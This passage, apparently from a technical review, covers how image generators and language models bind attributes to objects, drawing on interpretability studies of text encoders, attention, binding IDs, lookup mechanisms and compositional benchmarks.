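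To find out whether a model uses the pairing, researchers have to change the pairing inside the model and see whether the output changes. Uselis and colleagues did part of this by subtracting the vector for one object from CLIP's vector for a scene and adding the vector for another. In CLEVR scenes, the edited image vector was closest to the real vector for the intended new scene at least 97% of the time. This shows that the object vectors can be swapped, but the researchers only compared the edited vector with other image vectors and tested it with probes. The equivalent test for an image generator would be to swap the two colours inside the model, without changing the prompt, and see whether the apple turns blue and the cup turns red.

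## How image generators attach attributes to objects

To draw "a red apple and a blue cup", an image generator has to apply "red" to the patches that will become the apple. The pairing of "red" with "apple" can get lost in the text encoder, in attention or during the denoising steps.

### Mixing in the text encoder

Encoders mix information from neighbouring words. *TIE* (2026) describes how CLIP reads in only one direction, so each token can draw only on itself and the tokens before it. In "a red apple and a blue cup", the vector for "cup" can pick up some of "red", and the vector for "blue" can pick up some of "apple", either of which could mislead the image network. The vector for "apple" can't pick up anything from "blue", which comes later.

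The vectors at the end of the prompt mix attributes the most. CLIP pads short prompts with copies of an end-of-text token, and *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024) points out that these copies collect attributes from every object mentioned before them. An image patch that attends to them receives both red and blue, with little information about which object each color belongs to.

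In T5, each word's vector can draw on the words both before and after it, so content could in principle mix even more. In *Follow the Flow*, Kaplan, Toker and colleagues (2025) measured this mixing, mainly in FLUX.1 schnell, a fast version of FLUX.1 that uses T5. They encoded a whole prompt, kept the vectors for one word or phrase, replaced all the others with blank padding and generated an image from the result. When they kept only "dog" from "a green dog", the picture showed no trace of green. Across 15,950 pairs of words or phrases, one carried content from the other in only 11%, and that content came from later words about as often as from earlier ones.

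T5 produces one vector for "green" and another for "dog". These vectors usually don't link the colour to the object in a form that the image network uses, so the image network has to connect them.

One word in a prompt can change how an image generator interprets another. *DALLE-2 is Seeing Double* (Rassin, Ravfogel and Goldberg, 2022) reported this in OpenAI's DALL-E 2. The prompt "a fish and a gold ingot" produced a golden fish in all 12 images, but in none when the word "gold" was left out. Across six such prompts, the property also appeared on a second object in 97.2% of images, compared with 15.2% for control prompts. With 17 prompts that had a double meaning, such as a bat flying over a baseball stadium, the model drew both meanings in 80.3% of images. A prompt for a construction site and "a tall, long-legged, long-necked bird" produced construction cranes alongside the birds, although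 it didn't include the word "crane".

The researchers chose these prompts to trigger the problem, so the percentages don't show how common it was. They also did not determine whether the encoder or the image generator caused it.

Kaplan and colleagues tested whether the text encoder causes FLUX.1 to misinterpret ambiguous words. They collected 110 prompts where the context makes the meaning clear but the picture shows the wrong one, such as baseball bats for "bats fly around a baseball stadium". In 93% of cases, the ambiguous word's vector produced the wrong meaning on its own. They then encoded the word with only its own modifiers, as in "bats fly", and put the resulting vector back into the full prompt. Wrong meanings fell from 94% to 14% in FLUX.1 schnell and from 79% to 20% in FLUX.1 dev, a slower version. This is strong evidence that the encoder causes this kind of error. But "red" isn't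 ambiguous in the way "bat" is, so the result is only weak evidence about how often the encoder causes colour swaps.

### Reading the prompt through attention

Even if every word vector is clean, attention can apply it to the wrong part of the image. The softmax that sets the attention weights never gives a word a weight of exactly zero. If a patch of the cup scores 2 points higher for "blue" than for "red" before the softmax, "blue" gets 88% of the weight the two words share, and "red" still gets 12%. Later layers can cancel this out, but nothing restricts "red" to one object. *The Attention Triangle in Audio-Video Models* (2026) gives this lack of exclusivity as the reason features leak between objects.

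Sometimes the attention weights are in the wrong place. *Training-Free Structured Diffusion Guidance for Compositional Text-to-Image Synthesis* gives an example in which the prompt mentioned a bird and a bear. The attention map for "bird" covered part of the bear's face as well as the bird, and the generated bear had a beak.

Each object's location also has to be set before the network can give the object its attributes. To apply "red" to the apple's patches, the network has to identify those patches, but at the first denoising step the whole image is noise.

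### Two ways to solve the same task

In *Circuit Mechanisms for Spatial Relation Generation in Diffusion Transformers*, Wang, Fan and Pan (2026) trained small image generators from scratch to study how a network attaches attributes to objects. Each of the 10,000 training pictures had two different shapes, one red and one blue, on a grey background. The captions took the form "red square is to the lower left of blue triangle", with each colour word left out half the time.

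Some models used T5 or CLIP as the text encoder, and others used a random vector for each token. The random vectors carry no information about a word's meaning or its neighbours, so the image network has to learn to work out both itself. One version added a signal for each token's position in the sentence, and another didn't. The table shows the results for the largest models. The last column is for prompts with an extra "the" before the second object, which the training captions didn't have.

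| Text vectors | Right colours | Right shapes | Right pairing | Right relation | Relation with extra "the" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, with positions | 93% | 88% | 86% | 84% | 86% |
| Random, no positions | 90% | 86% | 42% | 21% | 21% |
| T5 | 89% | 86% | 82% | 81% | 50% |
| CLIP | 90% | 81% | 77% | 76% | 78% |

Random vectors with positions worked about as well as T5, so the image network can learn the pairing from word identity and word order alone. Without positions, the prompt becomes a bag of words, so "red square above blue circle" and "blue square above red circle" give the network the same vectors. The model still drew the right colours and shapes, but its score for pairing was about half of what it was with positions, and its score for the relation was half of that. We'd expect these scores if the model guessed twice, first which shape is red and then which one is on top.

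The models consistently learned colours first, then shapes, then which colour went with which shape, and finally the relation between the shapes. With T5, they learned everything sooner and the stages were closer together. Partway through training, a model can therefore draw a square and a circle, one red and one blue, but give each the other's colour.

Wang and colleagues next looked for the attention heads responsible. A head is one of several attention operations that run in parallel in a layer, each with its own weights. The models reached similar accuracy but worked in different ways.

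With random vectors and positions, two heads split the job. The first matched relation words to places in the image. For "above", it gave the most weight to patches near the top, starting at the first denoising step. Its output marked the patches where the first-named object should go, and a second head, two layers later, sent the shape word to those patches. Removing the first head's access to the relation words cut relation accuracy from 67% to 33%, and removing the second's access to the shape words cut shape accuracy from 90% to 76%. Removing other heads made little difference. Feeding the first head's mark directly into the second head made it attend to the word "square". Without the mark, the second head showed only a weak pattern.

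With T5, hiding the relation word from the image network had little effect, but hiding the second shape word lowered accuracy on shapes, pairing and relations by 50%. T5 had already mixed information from the whole sentence into the shape word's vector, so the network could get both the relation and the object from that one token. To check this, the researchers took the vector for "square" in a prompt that put a circle to its lower left, subtracted the part that stood for "lower left" and added the part for another direction. The objects moved to match the new direction but kept their shapes and colours.

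Getting all the information from one token was fragile. Adding "the" before the second object reduced relation accuracy from 81% to 50%, because it shifted that object's vector slightly in a direction that the network treated as a change of position. Accuracy in pairing colours with shapes rose from 82% to 89%. The CLIP model also relied mainly on the second shape word, but the extra "the" didn't make it less accurate, so packing the information into one token can't fully explain the fragility.

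Wang and colleagues found that T5's vector for the second shape also held some information about that shape's colour, though colour accounted for only about 5% of the vector's variation. This may still be compatible with the dog that had no green in it, because Kaplan and colleagues tested what FLUX.1 draws from a vector rather than measuring the vector itself.

### Tracing features in FLUX.1

In models trained on millions of ordinary pictures, single heads are harder to interpret. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trace features instead, where a feature is a pattern of activity that tends to stand for something recognisable, such as red regions or the word "left". They worked mainly on FLUX.1 schnell. Its first 19 blocks process text and image separately and connect them only through joint attention. The method goes roughly like this:

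1. Each block contains small networks that process every text and image vector individually. The researchers train a replacement for each one, called a transcoder, which approximates its output using 49,152 possible features, only a few of them active at once.
2. They choose a prompt, a denoising step and a target feature, such as one that is active on blue regions.
3. They fix the attention weights at the values they had for this image, along with one part of the normalisation. The rest of the calculation is then linear, so the target's input splits into a sum of contributions from earlier features.
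4. They do the same for the strongest sources, up to 1,000 times, then merge copies of the same feature from different positions and drop the weakest links.

The result is an attribution graph. If h is the input to the target feature, then

h = b + Σ zᵢwᵢ + r

where zᵢ is how active source feature i is, wᵢ is how much one unit of it changes the target, b is a constant, and r covers the raw inputs and whatever the transcoders failed to reproduce. A source with a positive wᵢ pushes the target up and one with a negative wᵢ pushes it down. The graph suggests a cause, which the researchers test by turning features up or down and generating the picture again.

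FLUX.1 schnell makes a picture in four steps. In the graphs for 20 target features in the image, text supplied 89.9% of the contributions at the first step and 5.4% at the last. Suppressing the text features for "cat" in the first two steps removed the cat from 72.2% of images, while suppressing them just as strongly in the last two steps removed it in none of 36 attempts. Text's share also fell in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, but more slowly, and was still about a third at the end. In FLUX.1, if an attribute hasn't been attached to the right object by about halfway, the prompt is unlikely to attach it later.

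The graphs also linked color to position. For the prompt "a red house on the left and a blue car on the right", the graph for red included a text feature for "left". When the prompt swapped the objects' positions, the graph included the feature for "right" instead. Strengthening the "right" feature and weakening the "left" feature moved the red object to the right half in 85% of images.

### A red leak into a blue cup

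If colours leak between objects, the graph for one colour should contain traces of the other. Mazur and colleagues checked this with the prompt "a red apple and a blue cup". The graph for blue contained mostly features related to blue, but also a few text features for red, whose contributions were 10 to 100 times weaker than the strongest ones.

The researchers then amplified these stray red features for 16 prompts that each described one red and one blue object, making five images per prompt. The blue object turned red in 25% of images, and the surroundings turned red instead in 62.5%. Amplifying the features more strongly didn't turn more of the blue objects red.

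The stray features appeared in the graph only with some starting noise. For the apple and the cup, the cup turned red in three of five images. In the other two, where the red features were missing from the graph for blue, the cup stayed blue and the background changed colour. This fits the idea that the features leak only when they connect to the cup's colour, but the sample is small.

The experiment shows that these features can produce leakage, but not that they cause it in ordinary use, because the researchers created the errors by turning the features up. A more direct test would be to find images where the cup has already turned red and see whether turning the features down makes it blue. The researchers also didn't amplify red features from outside the graph for comparison, and amplifying almost any feature related to red might turn something red.

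### Objects with a usual colour

The experiments on learned expectations are more convincing because they corrected errors that the model made by itself. When asked for a white stop sign, a black ladybird or a blue pomegranate, FLUX.1 schnell usually drew it red. The graph for the red feature suggested that this happened because text features associated with the words "stop sign" often raised the red feature's activation more than features for "white" lowered it.

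The researchers suppressed the red feature, either alone or with three text features that fed into it. To check whether the graph had helped them choose good features, they also tried three chosen only because they are often active at the same time as the red one. One person judged 30 images for each of eight prompts, without knowing which method had produced them.

| Features suppressed | Requested colour | Object destroyed |
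|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | 1% |
| The red feature | 56% | 0% |
| The red feature and three often active with it | 77% | 22% |
| The red feature and three from its graph | 82% | 14% |

Suppressing the sources clearly worked better than suppressing the red feature alone, so the object's name was bringing in the unwanted colour. The advantage of choosing the sources from the graph is less certain. The 5-point difference in colour wasn't statistically significant, and when a vision language model judged the same images, the difference in destroyed objects shrank to 2.5 points. Nearly all the objects destroyed by suppressing the graph's features came from one prompt, for a blue strawberry, which failed all 30 times. A strawberry may not be recognisable without its red.

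In these experiments, the red of a stop sign and the red of a neighbouring apple both enter the image through text features that feed a colour feature. This helps explain why leakage and a learned expectation can look the same in a finished image.

On average, features in the graphs explained only 46% of an image target's input, and another 30% came from transcoder errors and from links that the method had cut off. The transcoders covered 16 of the model's 57 blocks. The method also holds the attention weights fixed, which is an especially serious limitation for studying binding because a graph can show that "red" reached the cup but not why the cup's patches attended to "red". Mazur and colleagues found their examples by browsing about 2,000 features and building about 150 graphs, so the examples may be unusually clear.

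### Encoder or image network

Early researchers had good reason to blame the text encoder. CLIP behaves much like a bag of words when it matches captions to images, and it was the only text encoder in early versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Improving Compositional Attribute Binding in Text-to-Image Generative Models via Enhanced Text Embeddings*, Zarei, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) call CLIP one of the primary causes of binding failures. They improved binding in Stable Diffusion by training only a linear map on CLIP's output. CLIP's vectors therefore already contained more information about which attribute belonged to which object than the image network was using, as was also the case with the linear map that helped CLIP choose the right caption.

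The encoder's vectors can also predict failures. Wu and Summa (2026), in *Where to Look Is Not How to Fix*, compared common requests with rare ones, such as a blue pizza. They measured how far the vectors for a full prompt differed from what a simple rule would predict from the colour, the object and the context separately. If h is the real vector and ĥ the predicted one, their measure is essentially

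R = ‖h − ĥ‖ / ‖h‖

A score based on R separated all the common prompts from all the rare ones. If one prompt led to a binding failure and another didn't, the failing prompt had the higher score about 85% of the time.

Lowering R did not fix the pictures when Wu and Summa tried it on six prompts. The vectors moved closer to the rule's prediction, but the share of the object in the requested colour fell. Strengthening attention to the colour word inside the image network raised that share, though only by 2.7 percentage points. A high R may therefore indicate that a combination is rare, and so hard for the image network whatever the encoder does. These prompts tested one object with an unusual colour, so most of the errors were probably not leaks from a second object.

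The best evidence about newer models comes from removing all context from the encoder's output. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with an average over unrelated sentences that had the same word in the same position. The new vector for "red" encoded the word and its position, second in the prompt, but no information about an apple.

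Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 schnell and FLUX.2 Klein could still produce good pictures from vectors without context. A vision language model rated these pictures at least as good as the normal ones in 65% or more of comparisons for most models and prompt sets. It rated the normal pictures at least as good in 70 to 90%. Scores on GenEval, which includes two-colour prompts, were about the same with either kind of vector. Context matters more for long, detailed prompts, where the pictures made without it were at least as good only 42 to 57% of the time.

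These three models use diffusion transformers. Older models such as Stable Diffusion XL use a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image to a coarse grid, then expands it. With the context-free vectors, Stable Diffusion XL's pictures were at least as good as normal only 4% of the time, and Stable Diffusion 2.1's only 0.2%. Spingarn and colleagues conclude that U-Nets depend on the encoder to interpret the sentence, while transformers can do it themselves. Scores this low could also mean that the older models failed just because the vectors were unfamiliar. But the researchers found a similar contrast when they trained both kinds of network on simple synthetic images with the same T5 encoder. The transformer scored 68% and the U-Net 26%.

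This result is consistent with Kaplan and colleagues' finding that some wrong meanings came from the encoder. A transformer may not need context from the encoder and may still produce errors when that context is wrong. Kaplan and colleagues fixed those errors by removing most of the context from the ambiguous word.

A clean prompt can still produce the wrong picture. When Mazur and colleagues asked for a bicycle with square wheels, the text features for roundness weakened as they should, but the wheels stayed round. *ORCA* (2026) notes that binding failures persisted after developers added T5 to CLIP. It argues that the encoder preserves the pairing of attributes with objects, but in a language-shaped form that the image network never learned to match with what it draws.

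In older models that use CLIP and a U-Net, the text encoder and the way the image network uses its output are both likely sources of binding errors. In current diffusion transformers, the evidence points more to the image network, at least for short prompts about colours. The text encoder still matters when a word is ambiguous or the prompt is long.

### From toy models to real ones

Wang and colleagues' main positive result was that their small transformers learned which attributes go with which objects from word identity and order alone. This seems to carry over to large models trained on ordinary pictures. Spingarn and colleagues found that these models can often match attributes to objects using the same information.

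The particular circuits are less likely to carry over to real models. Wang and colleagues tried their methods on PixArt-Sigma, an open image generator, which placed objects with some success for only 8 of 30 pairs. For "A dog is on the left of a human", most of the information about position was in the relation word, with some in the nouns, whereas in their own T5 model the relation word hardly mattered. The failure with "the" may also be specific to the toy model, because real models train on far more varied captions.

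The toy experiment is also better evidence about shapes and relations than about colours. It used only two colours, and according to the published recipe the training captions always named the red shape first, so word order was enough to get the colours right during training. The researchers also tested prompts that named the blue shape first, but they didn't identify a head that carries colour words, although they did identify heads for shapes and relations.

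In *When Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, Jeong, Uselis and colleagues (2026) used more colours. Their pictures showed a sphere and a cube, each in one of ten colours, which gives 100 combinations. They left some combinations out of training but made sure the models saw every colour on both shapes. The more combinations they left out, the worse the models did on the missing ones. These models used a small encoder for the requested properties instead of a large language model, so blurred word vectors from a large encoder can't explain the failures. Colours were still easier to recombine than counts or spatial relations.

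Real training sets also cover only some of the possible combinations, so the same problem could occur in deployed models. Testing for it is harder in those models because nobody can easily check which pairings appeared among billions of captions. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) gives an account of how small models recombine what they have learned, but it describes its experiments on Stable Diffusion XL as only suggestive and leaves open whether the same mechanism operates in real image generators.

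## How language models keep track of who has what

To answer "Who loves pie?" after reading "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie", a language model has to learn from the text who loves what and retain that information until the question. This is the same problem as making the apple red and the cup blue. General knowledge about pie doesn't help, and neither does a bag of words, because "Pete loves pie, Ann loves jam" contains the same words.

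Language models are convenient for studying attribute binding because the answer is a single word. Most of the research uses activation patching, in which researchers run a model on two texts, copy some of the internal values from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes.

### Binding IDs

*How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that a model gives both halves of a pair the same internal label, called a binding ID. In one of the paper's examples, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. Alice and France would get label 1, and Bob and Thailand would get label 2. To say where Bob lives, the model would look for the country with Bob's label. The labels work much like numbers on Kahneman and Treisman's object files, since label 1 is the same no matter who is mentioned first.

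If this is right, the model's vector for a country should be roughly a sum of two parts:

vector = f(country) + b(k)

where f(country) stands for the country and b(k) is the label of the k-th pair. Feng and Steinhardt tested this mainly on LLaMA-30B, using texts with two pairs:

- **Substitution:** They replaced the vectors for France with those for the first country in another text. The model then favoured the new country's capital for Alice and still favoured Bangkok for Bob.
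- **Moving:** They changed the model's position signals so that the two people, or the two countries, traded places. The answers hardly changed.
- **Swapping labels:** They estimated b(2) − b(1) by averaging over many texts, then added it to the first country's vector and subtracted it from the second's. This turns f(France) + b(1) into f(France) + b(2), so France should now belong to Bob.

After the label swap, the model gave the original answers at most 3% of the time, down from at least 99%. Swapping the people's labels had the same effect. Swapping both sets of labels brought accuracy back to at least 97%, because the labels matched again. Adding random vectors made almost no difference.

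This is strong evidence that the model uses the labels, because changing them changed the answers while the text stayed the same. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, though they found a different mechanism in one question-answering task. But with only two pairs, it is hard to tell whether the labels are arbitrary tags or mean "first" and "second".

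### Labels that record order

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, tested Llama 2 7B on lists of seven pairs, such as coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the model's middle layers, the vectors for the boxes lined up along one direction in the order the text mentioned them. Moving the vector for Box Z one step along this direction changed the model's answer for that box from the coffee to the stone, and moving it two steps changed the answer to the map. Some steps repeated or skipped an item, because the model encodes order on a continuous scale.

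This is compatible with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that moving the words made little difference, because order is different from position in the text. Adding "I will find out that" before the list shifts every word without changing which box comes second. Feng and Steinhardt also moved the words after the model had computed their vectors, which would already have included a label for "first".

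Labels can have more than one part. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) used texts that give several facts about each person, such as where they were born and where they live now. The vectors for the cities formed a grid, with the order of the people along one side and the order of the relations along the other. Moving a city's vector to another cell changed the model's predictions. A model given a prompt for a big red apple and a small blue cup would need something similar, because each object has two attributes.

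Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) explain in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* how a model can use such labels to find an answer, through a mechanism they call a lookback. The model copies a label to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier word next to the information the model may need. The other copy, the pointer, sits where the model has to answer. Attention matches the pointer with the address and brings the information to the pointer's position.

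In one story given to Llama 3 70B, the first character fills a container with beer and the second fills another with coffee. To say what the second character thinks is in the second container, the model uses two lookbacks. The first lookback finds the label "second drink", and the second uses that label to find the word "coffee".

To test this, the researchers copied the vector at the final token from another story, where the right answer was tea and tea was the first drink, into the original story. When they copied it from a layer after the 56th, the model answered "tea", because it had already retrieved the word by then. When they copied it from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied vector must have contained a pointer to the first drink, which was beer in the original story. The test used 80 stories that the model could already answer correctly,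 so it doesn't explain how the model fails.

### Three ways to find the answer

Finding the second item in a list is easy, but finding the eleventh of twenty requires a precise record of order. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, tested lists of up to 20 entries and found that models combine three mechanisms:

- **Positional:** The model stores the position of the entry the question is about and takes the answer from that position.
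- **Lexical:** The model stores the word in the question, such as "Ann", and looks for the entry that contains it.
- **Reflexive:** The model stores a pointer that leads directly to the answer word.

Normally all three lead to the same answer. To separate them, Gur-Arieh and colleagues patched between pairs of texts like these:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
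| Original text | Ann, ale | Joe, jam | Pete, pie | Tim, tea | What does Tim love? | tea |
| Other text | Joe, ale | Ann, pie | Pete, jam | Tim, tea | What does Ann love? | pie |

They copied the final token's vector from the other text into the original, at the last layer before the model retrieves its answer. Each mechanism then predicts a different word:

- Ann is second in the other text, and the second entry in the original is Joe's, so the positional mechanism gives "jam".
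- The lexical mechanism looks for Ann in the original text and gives "ale".
- The reflexive mechanism follows its pointer to "pie", which is also in the original text.

If the patch had no effect, the model would still answer "tea".

Models need the reflexive mechanism because each token can draw only on earlier ones. In "Tim loves tea", the model computes the vector for "Tim" before it reads "tea", so that vector can't record what Tim loves. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model instead passes a pointer to "Tim" forward to "tea" and retrieves it from there.

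In the patching test, the model might also have answered "pie" because the researchers had copied over the finished answer. To check, they changed the other text so that Ann loved cod, which the original text didn't mention. Patching at the same layer didn't make the model answer "cod", but patching one layer later did. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer, which had nothing to point to in the original text.

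Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested nine models from the Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters. All nine models did two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. The results were similar across models and tasks. In lists of 20 entries, position controlled nearly all the answers at the beginning and end, but only about 20% in the middle. There the model relied more on the other two mechanisms, mostly the reflexive one when the answer was the first word of its entry and the lexical one when it was the last.

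Some patched answers matched none of the three predictions. These clustered around the position that the patch pointed to, so the positional signal hadn't disappeared in the middle of the list but had become blurred. The researchers built this into a formula for the score that the model gives entry i:

score(i) = a·N(i; p, σ²) + b·1(i = l) + c·1(i = r)

Here p, l and r are the entries that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms point to. N is a bell curve centred on p, and its width σ depends on where p is in the list. The other two terms each add to the score of only one entry, because 1(i = l) is 1 when i is l and 0 otherwise. The weights b and c also depend on where l and r are in the list.

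The researchers fitted the formula to Gemma 2 2B on a task about musicians, their instruments and their styles of music. On a scale from 0 to 1, its predictions had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's actual probabilities. Removing the blur but keeping all three mechanisms lowered this to 0.85. Using position alone, with no blur, gave 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 from treating all 20 entries as equally likely. These scores measure how similar two sets of probabilities are, not how many answers the formula gets right, although the 0.95 is often described as 95% agreement.

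### Errors from neighbouring entries

Blurred positions could explain why a model that needs the eleventh entry might use the tenth or twelfth. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues removed the words that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms needed, the model relied on position alone and its answers spread over nearby entries. Normally those two more precise mechanisms correct the blur. The 20% figure therefore isn't an accuracy rate. In one of their tests, the model answered 98% of questions correctly when the researchers didn't intervene.

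Neighbour errors should become more common when the sharper mechanisms weaken. The researchers tested this by adding up to 500 tokens of filler between entries, for a total of about 10,000 tokens. The lexical mechanism weakened, and the positional signal nearly vanished for most of the first half of the list. They suggest this may be why models often miss information in the middle of long texts.

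Changes to one entry can also affect its neighbours. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) reports that when a text removed an object from a box, a Mistral model also became less likely to answer with objects in other boxes. The effect depended on how close the boxes were in the text, and it mostly disappeared when the prompt included two worked examples. The same kind of error occurs in vision. *Diagnosing Dense Same-Class Attribute Misbinding in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses the term "adjacent misbinding" for giving an object the attribute of the one next to it.

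However, neighbours may not cause most ordinary errors. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models*, studied mistakes that models made without patching. An entry's position in the list helped predict whether the model would get it wrong, but the wrong answers came from neighbouring entries no more often than chance. The models also did best on early entries, with no improvement at the end. The researchers put 256 filler tokens between the list and the question, which may explain the difference, but they didn't test this.

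They also measured how many pairs models can handle. In 11 models with up to 3 billion parameters, the number of pairs at which recall had fallen halfway to chance grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.82, so doubling a model's size would raise it by about 77%. Training matters too. In a broader comparison, the Pythia models fell below the halfway mark at 3 to 6 pairs, even though the largest had 29 times as many parameters as the smallest. Qwen2.5 reached 24 pairs, the longest list in the test, with only 3 billion parameters.

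A model that answers wrongly may still encode the correct pairing. In *Legible Failures* (2026), Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari found that probes could recover the correct pairing in about 32% of such cases, compared with the 12.5% expected from picking one of the eight listed options at random.

### How training on pictures changes text lookup

The mechanism a model learns depends partly on which shortcuts its training data allows. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues show this in *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) with a task about coloured shapes. The model reads that there is a red circle and a green triangle, then that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. When asked which item goes with red, it should answer "item A". The question doesn't mention the circle, so the model has to connect red to the item through the shape.

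The researchers trained a 12-layer model on text descriptions of up to eight objects. It reached perfect accuracy on lists of that length but averaged 37.2% on longer ones. They then continued training on pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and finally on a mixture of 20% pictures and 80% text. Training never included more than eight objects at once, but the model's accuracy on longer text lists rose to 69.5%.

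Patching showed that the text-trained model had relied almost entirely on position. It found where "red" was in the first list, separately found where each shape was, and matched the two positions. It never attached the colour to the shape. After training on pictures, the model copied the colour into the shape's vector. Buzeta and colleagues found two versions of what happened next:

- In one, the item also picks up the colour, and the model searches for the item marked "red".
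- In the other, the model uses "red" to find the circle, then uses the circle to find the item.

The version a model learned varied with the image encoder and even with the random starting weights. Both versions find the answer by its content, so a longer list doesn't require the model to count to a position that wasn't in its training data.

The researchers think pictures had this effect because a red circle can appear anywhere in an image, so its location doesn't help answer the question. Pictures may also have helped because they take up many more tokens than short descriptions, which gives the model practice with longer inputs. To test this, the researchers spread out the text descriptions with dummy tokens that the model couldn't attend to. This raised accuracy to 57.5%, so practice with longer inputs explains only part of the gain. Using both pictures and dummy tokens gave 83.6%.

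Released models show a similar pattern. Qwen3-VL-8B, which can process pictures, scored 76.0% on a text-only lookup task, while the language model it is based on scored 62.6%. Qwen3-VL-8B also relied more on content, relative to position, than the language model did. This is weaker evidence than the controlled experiment because the two models may differ in more than their exposure to pictures.

More varied text can also remove shortcuts. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained models to continue patterns such as ABA and ABB. In some training sets, each word always played the same role, either A or B. Models trained on these sets did nearly perfectly on similar patterns, but swapping the roles inside the model almost never changed the answer. When any word could play either role, the swap worked 98% of the time. In a second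 task, which paired entities with attributes, more varied data also helped binding IDs emerge. Signs of them appeared even in simple networks without attention.

### Newer and larger models

Architecture still affects which mechanism a model relies on most. In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) repeated the patching tests on 22 open models with up to 72 billion parameters. Thirteen have a standard design that supplies position information the same way in every layer. The other nine, including Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, vary how they supply it between layers. The positional mechanism was the most common of the three in every standard model and in none of the others. Among answers that matched one of the three mechanisms, it accounted for 65% in Qwen2.5 72B and 22% in the smallest Gemma 4 model.

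The mechanism a model uses also depends on the task. Enouen and Galhotra found that position was the leading mechanism in Qwen3 across 29 tasks, whereas Buzeta and colleagues found that content lookup was more common than position in the same model family.

Looking up entries by content works less well when their names are similar. Enouen and Galhotra compared small models that shared a training recipe. One had position information in every layer, and another had it only in layers that see a short stretch of nearby text. The second model relied more on content and was much better at finding several values at once, scoring 80.8% against 35.0% on one such task. But it was worse at picking one entry from four, especially when the names overlapped. It scored 88.2% against the first model's 97.0% when the names had no words in common, and 57.4% against 84.6% when they shared two of their four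 words. This resembles the interference between objects that share features, although here the shared parts are words.

Models can also make mistakes when one word belongs to two pairings. In *Slot Machines*, Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) gave models the text "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food. Bob prepares and Alice consumes drinks." Here, "food" goes with both "Alice prepares" and "Bob consumes". Several large open models often got questions about such texts wrong, though most models were nearly perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro succeeded most consistently, but the researchers couldn't inspect those two models, so how they do it is unknown.

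Bogdan and Lindsey found that in Qwen3-32B, the vectors for one character also hold a separate copy of the previous character's trait. In "Alice is tall. Bob is cool", for example, the vectors in Bob's sentence still contain "tall". The model uses this copy to compare neighbours, but changing the copy has no effect when the model is asked which character is tall. A vector can therefore hold a neighbour's trait without causing a binding error.

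### Place and content in image generators

An image generator can also find an attribute by place, connecting "red" with "apple" because the words are next to each other or because they are the first colour and the first object. Or it can find the attribute by content, looking up "apple" and retrieving the "red" stored with it.

Image generators can often match attributes to objects from the words and their order alone, but they may not rely on position throughout the process. In Buzeta and colleagues' text task, word order was the only clue to which colour belonged to which shape, so even the models that retrieved by content had to use it first. An image generator could likewise use word order to link red to the apple, then store the colour as part of its representation of the apple.

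A small mistake in lookup may also have different effects in the two kinds of model. A language model will usually still choose the right word if it scores that word well above its neighbour. An image generator doesn't have to choose a single colour for the whole picture, so a little attention to the wrong word could tint part of the cup red. This may be one reason images show leakage as well as clean swaps.

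Reordering a long prompt could help show whether an image generator looks up attributes by position or by content. If it uses position, a cup with the wrong colour should tend to have taken it from an object named next to it in the prompt, so changing the order should change the error. If it uses content, the wrong colour should come more often from a similar object, such as another cup, wherever it appears in the prompt.

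## From one correct pair to a whole specification

A model that paints the apple red and the cup blue has met a short request. A longer one contains more requirements, and a single failure makes the whole picture wrong. If a model meets each of n requirements with probability p, and its success with one doesn't affect the others, it meets all of them with probability

P = pⁿ

With p = 0.95, a model meets all the requirements in a set of three 86% of the time, in a set of ten 60% of the time, and in a set of twenty 36% of the time. It needs p = 0.99 to meet all ten about 90% of the time. Raising p from 0.84 to 0.95 raises success on ten requirements from 17% to 60%.

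A low score on long prompts therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at combining things, because the model may just have had more chances to fail. A score clearly below pⁿ would be better evidence, because then the requirements must be making one another harder to meet.

### Prompts with three to ten atoms

GenEval 2, the benchmark that Kamath and colleagues released in December 2025 after auditing the first GenEval, makes this comparison possible. It has 800 prompts, 100 at each length from 3 to 10 atoms. For example, "Two metal toys" has three atoms, and "Seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants" has ten.

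A program fills in templates from a list of 40 objects, 18 attributes (colours, materials and patterns), six spatial relations, three verbs and the numbers two to seven. It combines them mostly at random, which produces requests such as "a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo". A model's learned expectations seldom help with these. The program uses the verbs only with animals, because other objects can't chase, play with or jump over one another.

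People evaluated 400 pictures from each of eight models, checking each atom separately. Only one person checked each picture, because in a pilot with 200 pictures all three annotators had agreed on 91%. The table shows how often four of the models got each kind of atom right.

| Model | Objects | Attributes | Counts | Positions | Verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion XL | 74% | 42% | 29% | 16% | 29% |
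| FLUX.1-dev | 88% | 68% | 56% | 37% | 44% |
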